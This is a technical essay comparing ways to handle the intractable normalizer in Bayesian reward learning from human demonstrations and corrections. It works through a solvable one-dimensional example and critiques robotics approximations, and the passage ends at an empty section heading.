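# Bayesian reward learning with an intractable normalizer: exchange, pseudo-marginal and likelihood-free methods compared with robotics approximations

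## Boltzmann models of human behavior and the normalizer they leave uncomputed

In reward learning, a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does. A reward function represents those wants by giving each course of behavior a number, which is higher for behavior the person likes better. Engineers can write the function by hand, but it is hard to write one that always produces the behavior they had in mind. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives this difficulty as the reason researchers turned to learning rewards from people.

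Much of the evidence comes from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task or guides the robot's arm through it; comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two candidate motions; and corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. Robot designers used to treat such pushes as disturbances, and the robot went back to its old motion as soon as the person let go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the pushes as observations of the objective the person has in mind.

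One observation of this kind fits many reward functions. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also takes it farther from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person may have cared about any of these (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026, *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*). In one of the paper's tests, a cup stood next to the laptop and only the laptop mattered, but none of the four models trained on arm corrections identified the laptop as the thing to avoid. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states more generally that infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behavior.

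This is a good reason to infer a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single best guess. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proposed this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* ("inverse reinforcement learning" is the older name for learning rewards from demonstrations). A robot with such a distribution can be cautious where the distribution is wide, or choose its next question to narrow it. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the learner narrows the distribution by picking the starting point of the next demonstration. Both uses depend on the width of the distribution being about right.

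### The Boltzmann model

A trajectory, written ξ, is a whole course of behavior, such as the sequence of states that a robot arm passes through from start to finish. Features are measurements that might matter to the person, such as the height of the hand above the table or the tilt of a cup. Adding up the features of every state along the trajectory gives a list of totals, Φ(ξ). The reward parameters θ (theta) are the unknown numbers that say how much the person cares about each feature. The usual reward is linear:

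R(ξ, θ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

If the features are the distance the hand travels and the total tilt of the cup, θ = (−1, −5) describes a person who minds a unit of tilt five times as much as a unit of travel.

People are not perfect teachers. Someone showing a robot how to carry a glass of water will not place every joint exactly where it ought to go. The Boltzmann model allows for this by letting the person pick any trajectory at all, but with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, write it for a robot arm as

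P(ξ | θ) = exp(β R(ξ, θ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β R(ξ′, θ)) dξ′

and the integral runs over every trajectory ξ′ that the person could have produced. The rationality coefficient β says how reliably the modeled person picks high-reward behavior. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows without limit only the best ones keep any probability. With a linear reward, β and θ enter the formula only as a product, so a person with β = 2 and θ = 3 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and θ = 6. No amount of behavior can separate the two, and in practice the designer usually sets β.

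Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), modeling drivers' route choices in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the Boltzmann formula from the principle of maximum entropy. Among all distributions over behavior whose average features match those of the observed behavior, they chose the one that assumes the least beyond that. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles for a choice whose reward is, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a smaller β. The model remains the default, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adopts it as the standard account of how an expert acts.

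The denominator Z(θ), called the normalizer or partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Knowing that a demonstration earned a reward of 12 under some θ is of little use without knowing what else the person could have earned under that same θ. Z(θ) changes with θ and provides that comparison. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) describes the partition function as a kind of average reward over all possible trajectories, so a demonstration that beats the average under one candidate goal is evidence for that goal.

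Bayes' rule turns the model around. Given a prior P(θ), which expresses what the robot believes before it sees any behavior, the posterior after one trajectory is proportional to P(ξ | θ) P(θ). Suppose now that the person gives K demonstrations ξ₁ to ξ_K, each chosen without regard to the others. Their probabilities multiply, and each brings its own copy of the normalizer:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξ_K) ∝ P(θ) exp(β [R(ξ₁, θ) + … + R(ξ_K, θ)]) / Z(θ)^K

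Errors in the normalizer therefore compound with each demonstration. If an approximation gets the ratio of Z at two values of θ wrong by 10%, then after ten demonstrations the posterior odds between those values are off by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6. With a bad normalizer, more data can make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

### When the normalizer is hard to compute

The difficulty of computing Z(θ) depends on the set of options the person chose from. When a person picks one of two motions, Z(θ) has two terms and can be computed exactly. For a demonstration, Jeon and colleagues model the person as choosing implicitly from all possible trajectories. Even on a coarse grid with ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 trajectories. For an arm moving through continuous space, the sum becomes an integral with one dimension per joint per time step, which has a known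 closed form only in special cases.

The normalizer for a correction can be easy or hard to compute, depending on which alternatives the modeler assumes. Jeon and colleagues treat a push as a choice among all the configuration changes the person could have forced on the arm, each of which deforms the rest of the trajectory differently. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the same push as a choice between the corrected trajectory and the one the robot was following, so the normalizer is again an easy sum of two terms. For corrections, then, the hard normalizer results from an assumption about which options the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about this unobserved set can spoil the inference. A free demonstration, though, has no obvious short list of alternatives.

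The normalizer is harder to compute when corrections build on one another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. The person can push only one arm at a time, and pushing it away from an obstacle brings the two arms closer together. A robot that interprets this push in isolation infers that the person wants the bag squeezed. Li and colleagues therefore score the whole sequence of corrections together, so their normalizer is an integral over every sequence the person could have given. The formula then contains a single Z instead of Z to the power K, but that Z covers a space with K times as many dimensions.

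Some models apply the Boltzmann rule to each action instead of each trajectory. The probability of an action then depends on its Q-value, the total reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. The normalizer at each step is a sum over the available actions, which can be short. But the Q-values also depend on θ, so the computation shifts to planning, which must be redone for each θ. This is feasible in a small grid world. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes the same approach as computationally prohibitive for continuous manipulation with a real arm, where the robot would have to solve nested planning problems for many partial demonstrations and many hypotheses.

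### Metropolis-Hastings and the ratio that remains

There is a second constant in the problem. To turn "proportional to" into "equal to" in Bayes' rule, one has to divide by the total probability of the data, P(D), which is an integral over every possible θ. For this constant statisticians have had a remedy for decades. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which goes back to a physics paper of 1953, draws samples of θ from the posterior without ever computing P(D):

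1. Start from some value θ.
2. Propose a new value θ′ at random, usually near θ.
3. Compute the acceptance ratio a, the posterior density at θ′ divided by the posterior density at θ. (If proposals from θ to θ′ are more or less common than proposals back, a further factor corrects for it.)
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below a, move to θ′. Otherwise stay at θ and count it once more.
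5. Repeat from step 2.

The chain always accepts a proposed move to a more probable value of θ and sometimes accepts a move to a less probable one. In the long run, it spends time in each region of θ in proportion to that region's posterior probability, so a histogram of its visits approaches the posterior.

Both densities in step 3 contain the factor 1/P(D), and it cancels. With K independent demonstrations and a symmetric proposal, what remains is

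a = [P(θ′) / P(θ)] × exp(β Σ [R(ξᵢ, θ′) − R(ξᵢ, θ)]) × [Z(θ) / Z(θ′)]^K

A computer can evaluate the first two factors immediately. The third does not cancel, because its two normalizers belong to different values of θ. *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay, 2006) named such posteriors "doubly intractable". Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of sampling methods that includes Metropolis-Hastings, is only approximate until it has run for infinitely many steps, and here each step also requires an infeasible computation. Murray et al. add that the usual term "normalizing constant" invites confusion, since Z is a function of the parameters being learned.

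In principle, proposing each θ′ with probability proportional to 1/Z(θ′) would eliminate the ratio, because the correction factor in step 3 would cancel the normalizers. Murray and colleagues considered this but did not pursue it, because such a proposal would be difficult to build without already knowing Z, and its proposals would be very poor since they would ignore the data.

Sampling trajectories at a fixed θ is easier than inferring θ, because both densities in the acceptance ratio then contain the same Z(θ), which cancels. Haran, Kang and Park (2026) point out in their review, *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, that the 1953 algorithm used this cancellation for a model of interacting particles. Simulating from such models has therefore counted as a solved problem since the earliest days of MCMC, although the chains are often slow. The most practical and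 best justified algorithms for inferring θ are less than about two decades old. Nearly all of them simulate behavior at a proposed θ and use the simulation in place of the intractable normalizer.

### The one-number example

A case small enough to solve by hand makes it possible to check any such method against the truth. Suppose that behavior is a single number x between 0 and 1, say how high a person lifts a cup between the table (0) and shoulder height (1). The reward is θ times x, so a large θ means that the person strongly prefers the cup high. Set β = 1, and let x be uniform on [0, 1] before the reward weights it. The normalizer is then an integral from any first calculus course:

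Z(θ) = ∫₀¹ exp(θx) dx = (e^θ − 1) / θ

At θ = 0, where the formula reads zero over zero, its limiting value is 1.

The person gives three demonstrations, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which add up to 2.4. The likelihood of θ is e^(2.4θ) / Z(θ)³, and its logarithm is 2.4θ − 3 log Z(θ). To find the peak, set the slope to zero. The slope of log Z(θ) is the average behavior that the model predicts at θ,

m(θ) = 1 / (1 − e^(−θ)) − 1/θ

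so the peak lies where 3 m(θ) = 2.4, which is to say where the predicted average equals the observed average of 0.8. At θ = 4.8 the first term is about 1.008 and the second about 0.208, and their difference is 0.8. The likelihood therefore peaks near 4.8.

| θ | Z(θ) | Predicted average x | Likelihood relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 3.19 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 4.8 | 25.1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
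| 8 | 372 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 13,563 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 24 million | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Statisticians call this distribution the continuous Bernoulli. In *The continuous Bernoulli*, Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham (2019) worked out its properties using a parameter λ, where θ = log(λ / (1 − λ)), and proved the rule about matching averages. They studied it because people training variational autoencoders, a kind of image-generating network, had routinely left out this normalizer, assuming that did no harm. Including it raised a lower bound on the log-likelihood by about 300 natural-log units on a standard set of handwritten digits.

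Now take a flat prior on θ from 0 to 20. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood over that range, and a little algebra puts it in the form

θ³ e^(−0.6θ) / (1 − e^(−θ))³

For θ above 4 or so, the denominator is close to 1 and the curve is nearly a gamma distribution, which rises quickly and falls off slowly. Numerical integration from 0 to 20 gives an exact posterior mean of about 6.2 and a standard deviation of about 3.4. The central 90% of the posterior runs from about 1.4 to 12.6. The mean is above the peak because the right-hand tail is long. The tail is long because, as the table shows, increasing an already large θ barely changes what the person does. The predicted average rises only from 0.92 at θ = 12 to 0.95 at θ = 20, and three demonstrations provide little evidence about differences that small.

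One step of Metropolis-Hastings shows how much the normalizer matters. Suppose the chain is at θ = 4 and proposes θ′ = 6. The prior is flat and contributes a factor of 1. The rewards contribute e^(2.4 × 2), or about 121.5, which alone would strongly favor the move. Z(4) is about 13.4 and Z(6) about 67.1, so the normalizers contribute (Z(4)/Z(6))³, or about 0.008. The product is 0.97, so the posterior density is nearly the same at both values.

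Unlike real trajectories, this example also has a formula for simulating a behavior exactly at any θ. The formula is x = log(1 + u(e^θ − 1)) / θ, where u is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

### Calibration, bias, variance and cost

A posterior's usefulness depends on how accurate its stated uncertainty is, and calibration is the usual way to make that accuracy precise. The test draws a true θ from the prior, simulates demonstrations from the Boltzmann model at that θ, runs the inference on them, and checks whether the 90% credible region (a region to which the inferred posterior gives 90% probability) contains the true θ. The inference is calibrated if, over infinitely many repetitions, the region contains the true θ 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, write the same condition as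 a double integral over true parameters and data.

The exact posterior meets the condition automatically. Given the demonstrations, the true θ is a random draw from the posterior, so a region with 90% of the posterior's probability contains it 90% of the time. Approximate posteriors lack this guarantee. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) note that the intervals from approximate posteriors can be too narrow, and that even a large number of simulations will not generally correct their coverage. If a bell-shaped posterior is three times too narrow, its 95% interval contains the truth only about half the time. Researchers can check for such failures with simulation-based calibration, a test introduced in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018).

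Calibration holds on average over the prior, not for each value of the parameter, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) stresses. In the one-number example, a central 90% interval leaves out some probability at each end, so it never contains a true θ of exactly 20, yet its coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 90%. Calibration also does not require learning anything. A robot that ignored every demonstration and always reported the interval from 1 to 19 would pass the test, because 90% of the prior lies there. Bürkner and colleagues therefore ask for sharpness as well, which means preferring the calibrated method with the smallest regions. The exact interval from 1.4 to 12.6 is sharper than the prior's, but by less than one might hope from three demonstrations.

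A method that works around Z(θ) can deviate from the exact posterior in different ways, which need different remedies. The distribution its sampler would converge to if run forever is the method's target, and the difference between this target and the true posterior is its bias. Haran and colleagues call a method asymptotically exact if it has no such bias. If it does, a longer run only reproduces the wrong distribution more precisely, and calibration generally fails too.

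Finite runs of the same sampler on the same demonstrations give somewhat different estimates, and the variance of the estimate measures that spread. It differs from the posterior's standard deviation of 3.4, which reflects how little three demonstrations reveal and which more computation cannot reduce. With 1,000 independent draws from the exact posterior, the estimate of the mean would typically be off by about 0.1, and four times as many draws would halve that error. Successive draws from a Markov chain are correlated, so real samplers need more draws for the same accuracy.

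The computing time for a longer run depends mostly on how many trajectories it has to simulate. Scoring an existing trajectory takes little computation, while producing a new one may require running a physics model of the arm and everything it touches. A sampler that makes 10,000 proposals and needs 100 new trajectories for each has to simulate a million. In the one-number example, generating a new behavior takes only a single logarithm, so the number of behaviors a method simulates there is a better guide to its computing time on a robot than its measured running time.

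## The case for quick approximations of the normalizer

When someone pushes a robot arm, the arm has to work out how to finish its motion while it is still moving. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that updating a full posterior over rewards during such pushes would generally be too slow, even with a few continuous features. The learner in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) faces similar limits on memory and delay because it infers an adversary's goals from each action as it arrives. A method that simulates thousands of new trajectories for every θ it considers will be too slow for these settings, even if it is exact.

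Quick approximations let the designer do the heavy computation before the interaction. To interpret a sequence of corrective pushes, Li and colleagues need the best score that any such sequence could have reached under each θ. They draw the times of the pushes at random, optimize the pushes with gradients, and store the resulting scores for a set of sampled θ. During the interaction, the robot computes only the numerator and looks up the stored scores. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) similarly caches one batch of trajectories and reuses it to score every candidate reward.

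Rough estimates of the normalizer Z have also been good enough to learn useful rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had people write a separate reward function for each training environment, then inferred a common one, using a plain Monte Carlo average to estimate Z. This took people 51.4% less time on average than tuning a single reward for all the environments at once, and the robot's regret in new environments (the reward it lost by not behaving optimally) was 69.8% lower. Most of the gain presumably came from dividing up the design work. The experiment also did not test the posterior's width, because the robot planned with the posterior mean.

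Another, more principled defense is that an approximate normalizer can be exact for a different model of the person. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues replaced the integral over all trajectories with a sum over 1,500, which they produced by drawing random reward parameters and running a trajectory optimizer on each. They concede that this "cannot be justified theoretically" but say it "works well in practice". However, the sum is the exact normalizer for a person who chooses among those 1,500 trajectories, and such a person may be at least as realistic as one who considers every trajectory the arm could follow. The drawback is that the posterior depends on where the optimizer puts its trajectories. If it puts twice as many in one region, the model treats the person as having had twice as many options there.

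Hoegerman and Losey sort existing methods by whether they leave Z out, average over sampled trajectories, or use only the best trajectory. They support the comparison with four propositions, two of which need amending.

### Leaving the normalizer out

The simplest approximation sets Z(θ) = 1. Hoegerman (2024) explains in *Inferring the Human's Objective for Human-Robot Interaction* that designers who do this assume Z is the same for every reward in their setting. For example, DemPref (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*) multiplies the prior by the exponentiated reward of the demonstrations and uses the result as a starting belief.

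In the one-number example, the likelihood then becomes e^(2.4θ), which rises all the way to the end of the prior at 20. The posterior mean is about 19.6, compared with the exact 6.2, and the central 90% of the posterior runs from 18.8 to almost 20. The demonstrations hardly affect this result. If the person had lifted the cup to only 0.1 all three times, the likelihood would be e^(0.3θ) and the mean would still be about 16.7, which would imply that someone who barely raises the cup strongly wants it high.

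Without Z, the answer also depends on where one puts the zero of the scale. Suppose the engineer measures height down from the shoulder, so the feature is x − 1 instead of x. The likelihood without Z becomes e^(−0.6θ), and the posterior mean drops from 19.6 to 1.7. The exact posterior does not change, because the shift multiplies the numerator and Z(θ) by the same factor. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) prove this invariance for their own model in *Inverse Reward Design* and point out that a reward should get no credit for raising the score of every trajectory at once.

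With a linear reward, the log of the numerator is linear in θ, so all the curvature of the log-likelihood comes from −K log Z(θ), whose second derivative is −Kβ² times the variance of the features under the model. This curvature limits the posterior on both sides. Without it, the demonstrations indicate a direction for θ but not how far to go, and only the prior limits the posterior in that direction.

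DemPref limits the damage in two ways. First, it restricts the reward parameters to length one or less, so they have less room to drift. If θ in the one-number example could lie only between 0 and 1, leaving out Z would raise the odds of 1 against 0 from 2.2 to 11, which is wrong but not extreme. Second, the robot asks the person to choose among a few trajectories. The normalizer for these answers is a short sum, which the robot can compute exactly. Bıyık and colleagues accordingly call the information from demonstrations imprecise and rely on the questions for detail. Enough answers can correct a bad starting belief, although the robot also uses that belief to choose its questions.

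Hoegerman and Losey illustrate the failure with a robot that holds a cup at an angle s between 0 (horizontal) and π/2 (vertical). The person wants the cup either horizontal, with reward −5(s + 1), or vertical, with reward −(π/2 − s), and the robot starts with equal probability on each. The horizontal reward is never above −5 and the vertical reward is never below −1.57, so a robot that compares raw rewards favors vertical whatever the person does. If β = 1 and the person holds the cup exactly horizontal, this robot assigns "horizontal" a probability of 3%. Including the two normalizers, which are easy integrals here, raises that probability to 95%.

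The paper's first proposition, that Z can be ignored if it does not depend on θ, is true because Z then cancels in Bayes' rule. The second proposition states that, for a linear reward and θ of length one, Z is constant if and only if the feature totals that trajectories can reach form a sphere centered at zero. Both directions of this claim are false, and a single feature is enough to show it. With one feature, θ can be only 1 or −1, and a sphere of radius 1 consists of the two points 1 and −1.

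Suppose there are ten possible trajectories, nine with feature value 1 and one with feature value −1. The values form a sphere, but with β = 1, Z(1) = 9e + 1/e, or about 24.8, and Z(−1) = 9/e + e, or about 6.0. Now suppose the feature is spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1. The interval is not a sphere, yet Z is e − 1/e, or about 2.35, for both values of θ. The proof requires only that every trajectory have a counterpart with the same reward under the other θ, and does not account for how many trajectories share each feature value.

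The correct condition is that the distribution of features be rotationally symmetric about zero, with trajectories spread equally in every direction. This symmetry makes Z constant at any β, and Z can be constant at every β only if the symmetry holds. Examples include trajectories spread evenly over a sphere, an evenly filled ball, and a bell curve with equal spread in all directions. Robot features are rarely close to symmetric. Distances and heights are never negative, so their distribution cannot be centered on zero unless the engineer shifts them, and even then one feature usually varies more than another. If the length of θ is also unknown, as in the one-number example, symmetry does not keep Z constant, because Z grows with the length. Hoegerman and Losey's practical advice that ignoring Z is seldom safe therefore still holds under the amended condition.

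### Averaging over sampled trajectories

One can estimate Z(θ) by drawing N trajectories uniformly at random and averaging their exponentiated rewards:

Ẑ(θ) = (1/N) Σ exp(β R(ξᵢ, θ))

Strictly, this estimates Z divided by the volume of the space of trajectories, but the volume does not depend on θ, so it cancels. The estimate is right on average for any N and converges as N grows. The designer has to know which trajectories are possible and draw enough of them.

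The one-number example shows how many that is. With x uniform on [0, 1], the average of e^(θx) is Z(θ) and the average of its square is Z(2θ). The variance of a single draw, relative to the square of its mean, is therefore

Z(2θ) / Z(θ)² − 1 = (θ/2) coth(θ/2) − 1

where coth(θ/2) = (e^θ + 1)/(e^θ − 1). At θ = 5 this is about 1.53. Averaging N draws divides it by N, so a relative error of 10%, or a relative variance of 0.01, takes about 150 draws.

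That takes little compute, but robot behavior has many dimensions. Suppose the person chooses ten such numbers independently, each with θ = 5. The averages multiply, so the relative variance of one draw is 2.53^10 − 1, or about 10,900, and the same 10% error needs about 1.1 million draws. Most random trajectories have almost no reward, and the few good ones that make up most of Z become harder to sample with each added dimension.

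Too few draws also introduce a bias, even though Ẑ is unbiased, because the likelihood contains 1/Ẑ^K. Write Ẑ = Z(1 + ε), where the error ε averages to zero. To second order,

1/(1 + ε)^K ≈ 1 − Kε + K(K + 1)ε²/2

The middle term averages to zero, but the last term makes the likelihood too high on average. At θ = 5, with K = 3 demonstrations and ten draws, the variance of ε is 0.153, so the expansion gives an inflation factor of 1 + 6 × 0.153, or about 1.9. With so few draws the omitted terms matter too, and numerical integration gives a factor of about 4. At θ = 1 the inflation is only about 5%, so the noise biases the posterior toward large θ. An unbiased estimate of 1/Z^K, which pseudo-marginal methods require, would avoid this bias.

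Using one fixed batch of draws for every θ, as a cached library does, causes a different problem. For large θ, the highest draw dominates the average, and Ẑ(θ)³ grows like e^(3θ x_max). If every draw lies below the demonstrations' average of 0.8, the numerator grows faster than Ẑ(θ)³ and the likelihood keeps increasing with θ. With ten uniform draws this happens with probability 0.8^10, or about one time in nine, and the posterior then concentrates at the upper end of the prior, as it would without a normalizer. In many dimensions, good demonstrations score higher than nearly all random trajectories, so this failure becomes the usual case.

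#### Importance sampling

Sampling more often where rewards are high reduces the number of draws needed. Importance sampling draws trajectories from a chosen distribution q and divides each exponentiated reward by the probability density q(ξ) to correct for the uneven sampling. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, applied this to maximum-entropy reward learning on robots without a prior model of their physics. They note that the ideal q is proportional to the exponentiated reward, which nobody can construct before learning the reward. Their program therefore alternates between drawing trajectories from its current controller, to estimate Z and improve the reward, and training the controller on the improved reward, which shifts the next draws toward better trajectories. A robot learned to place a dish gently in a rack this way.

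A well-chosen q can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose that in the one-number example q is the Boltzmann model at θ₀ = 4. The relative variance of one draw becomes Z(θ₀) Z(2θ − θ₀) / Z(θ)² − 1, which is about 0.034 at θ = 5. Four draws now give the accuracy that previously took 150, and in ten dimensions about 40 give the accuracy that took 1.1 million. On a robot, one could not compute the density of this q, because it contains Z(4). Finn and colleagues instead use a controller with a Gaussian distribution over trajectories. Its density is easy to calculate, but it fits the ideal distribution less well.

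The required number of draws grows as θ moves away from θ₀. At θ = 12, still inside the exact 90% region, the same q requires about 77 draws in one dimension and 30,000 in ten. Guided cost learning estimates a single best reward, so its controller only has to track one θ as it changes. Computing a posterior requires a good estimate of Z at every plausible θ, and one q may not cover them all when the posterior is wide.

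Finn and colleagues show that dropping the division by q, as some earlier methods had, makes the likelihood estimate inconsistent and fails to recover good rewards. When each batch was small, they also had to add the demonstrations to the drawn trajectories, because otherwise the objective frequently became unbounded. This is the same runaway likelihood as in the one-number example. Adding the demonstrations fixes it there too, because the highest demonstration, 0.9, exceeds the average of 0.8, so Ẑ³ eventually outgrows the numerator. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) builds this fix into the weights by treating the draws as coming half from the demonstrations and half from the controller.

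In 2025, Ghanem and colleagues still started from the same importance-sampled estimate of the normalizer. Its logarithm is the log of a sum over samples, which they could not update one observation at a time. They proved that a simpler loss, which is a plain sum, is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood if the cost and the sampling density are bounded. They minimized this bound, taking one step for each new observation, and outperformed several leading methods on their benchmarks. Minimizing the bound yields a single cost function, though, rather than a posterior.

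Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, go furthest in reducing the number of samples. Their normalizer sums over the demonstration and a few trajectories from an optimal-control solver, which replans each time the cost estimate changes. In tests with a simulated point moving around obstacles, they kept only the solver's latest trajectory, which leaves two terms in Z, and the method converged within two to six rounds. One of the two sampling methods they compared it with never learned to avoid the obstacles. A two-term sum is a very poor estimate of an integral over all trajectories, but it works here because each round needs only a good direction in which to change the cost, and because the program also checks that each change brings the solver's trajectory closer to the demonstration. Without that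 check and the other safeguards, the method failed.

#### Inverse reward design

The same difficulty arises when the evidence is a reward function that an engineer wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat such a function as a proxy for what the engineer really wants. The proxy w̃ was meant for a particular training environment, so the robot should trust it only as far as that environment tested it. Their model makes an engineer with true reward w more likely to write a proxy that leads to good behavior there:

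P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the average feature total of a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment. Z(w) integrates over every proxy the engineer could have written, and evaluating the integrand at each proxy requires solving a planning problem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a finite set of proxies, plans with each and adds up the exponentiated true rewards. They found that it helped to include the behavior that is best under the candidate w. At β = 1 this is the largest term the sum can have, so the approximation combines sampling with the best-trajectory method and keeps the likelihood from becoming arbitrarily large. The second replaces Z(w) with the normalizer for trajectories, raised to the power β. The robot then reasons as if it had seen β demonstrations with the proxy's feature totals.

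The test was a grid world where the engineer had forgotten about lava. The training map had only dirt, grass and targets, but 5% of the test map was lava. Robots that inferred a posterior and planned cautiously entered lava less often than robots that optimized the proxy as written. Every method performed worse when the proxy relied on the outputs of a terrain classifier.

In the simplest version, where lava has its own feature, the robot can succeed even with a poor approximation of the normalizer. No training trajectory touches lava, so the weight on lava multiplies zero in the numerator and in every term of Z, however Z is approximated. The posterior for that weight is therefore the prior, and a cautious robot avoids lava. The planner also helped by assuming the worst reward among the robot's posterior samples. This was much more reliable when it picked the worst reward separately at each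 time step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this compensates for the approximate inference, because a single sample no longer has to capture the worst case for every terrain.

### Using the best trajectory

The remaining class replaces Z(θ) with its largest term, the exponentiated reward of the best trajectory under θ. The likelihood of a demonstration becomes exp(−β × shortfall), where the shortfall is the best trajectory's reward minus the demonstration's. Finding the best trajectory is a standard planning problem, and roboticists have fast software for it. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) uses noisy gradient steps to sample trajectories in its main method. It similarly presents optimization as a convenient approximation to that method, and evaluates both on driving tasks.

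The approximation works fairly well in the cup example. With β = 1 and the cup held exactly horizontal, it gives "horizontal" a probability of 83%, compared with the exact value of 95%. It does badly in the one-number example. The best behavior is x = 1 for every positive θ, so the approximate likelihood is e^(2.4θ − 3θ) = e^(−0.6θ), which peaks at θ = 0. The posterior mean is 1.7.

The peak at zero would appear with any demonstrations if the reward is linear and its strength unknown. No shortfall is ever negative, and every shortfall is zero at θ = 0, so θ = 0 always explains the data best. More data make the error worse. Thirty demonstrations averaging 0.8 would lower the approximate posterior mean to about 0.17, while the exact posterior would narrow around 5. Fixing the length of θ in advance, as Bobu and colleagues do, removes this particular failure.

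#### The factor that the maximum drops

Li and colleagues justify their use of the maximum by Laplace's method, a standard way to approximate integrals with one dominant peak. The full method keeps a second factor. If the best trajectory lies in the interior of a d-dimensional space and earns reward R*(θ), then

Z(θ) ≈ exp(β R*(θ)) × (2π/β)^(d/2) / √det(−H(θ))

where H(θ) is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward at the best trajectory. The exponential is the height of the peak and the rest is its width. A sharply curved peak is narrow, so there are few alternatives nearly as good as the best one and Z is smaller. The bare maximum keeps only the height. That would be harmless if the width were the same for every θ, but H(θ) depends on θ.

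When the peak lies at the edge of the space, as in the one-number example, the slope determines the peak's width instead. Near x = 1 the exponentiated reward falls off at rate θ, so Z(θ) is approximately e^θ × 1/θ. The error is 58% at θ = 1 but less than 2% at θ = 4. With the factor 1/θ included, the likelihood becomes θ³ e^(−0.6θ) and the posterior mean is 6.6.

| Treatment of Z(θ) | Likelihood | Posterior mean | Central 90% |
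|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | θ³ e^(−0.6θ) / (1 − e^(−θ))³ | 6.2 | 1.4 to 12.6 |
| Left out | e^(2.4θ) | 19.6 | 18.8 to 20.0 |
| Maximum | e^(−0.6θ) | 1.7 | 0.1 to 5.0 |
| Maximum with slope factor | θ³ e^(−0.6θ) | 6.6 | 2.3 to 12.8 |

A robot that acts only on its best guess would lift the cup to shoulder height in all four cases, since x = 1 is best for any positive θ. This may partly explain why rough normalizers do well in tests of the robot's behavior. The differences between the cases would matter if the robot had to trade height against something else, such as spilling, or decide whether to ask another question.

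Levine and Koltun (2012) keep the width in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*. They expand the reward to second order around the demonstration itself, so they never have to search for the best trajectory. Writing g for the slope of the reward at the demonstration and H for its matrix of second derivatives, the approximate likelihood is

exp(½ gᵀH⁻¹g) × √det(−H) × (2π)^(−d/2)

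A reward scores well if the demonstration lies near the top of a peak (small g) and the peak is steep (large −H). The demonstration need not be the best trajectory overall. For example, if a driver takes every turn perfectly on a poorly chosen route, the method can still learn from the turns. The computation grows with the cube of the trajectory's length, or linearly with a linear approximation of the physics.

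The formula fails when the demonstration lies in a valley of the reward, because the determinant can then be negative and its logarithm undefined. Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that bends the reward downward everywhere, and gradually remove it during the optimization. In the one-number example, the reward is a straight line in x, so H is zero and the formula does not apply; that case needs the slope version.

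Bobu and colleagues use Laplace's method twice, and the two uses show what the width contributes. They keep the width when they estimate β from a push. The log-likelihood is then −βλD + (k/2) log β plus a constant, where λ is the weight on effort, D is how much more squared effort the person spent than necessary, and k is the number of dimensions of the push. It is largest at β = k/(2λD), so an efficient push indicates a reliable person. The (k/2) log β term comes from the width, and without it the best estimate of β would be zero for every wasteful push, for the same reason that the bare maximum favors θ = 0.

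To estimate θ, they expand around the robot's current trajectory, which is their best guess at the optimum, and the final formula has no width factor. The log-likelihood of a well-explained push is then linear in θ. Multiplying the likelihood by a Gaussian prior moves the center of the belief without changing its width. The update is fast enough to run during a push, but the likelihood alone never makes the robot more certain, however many pushes the person gives.

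#### Does a more rational person make the maximum exact?

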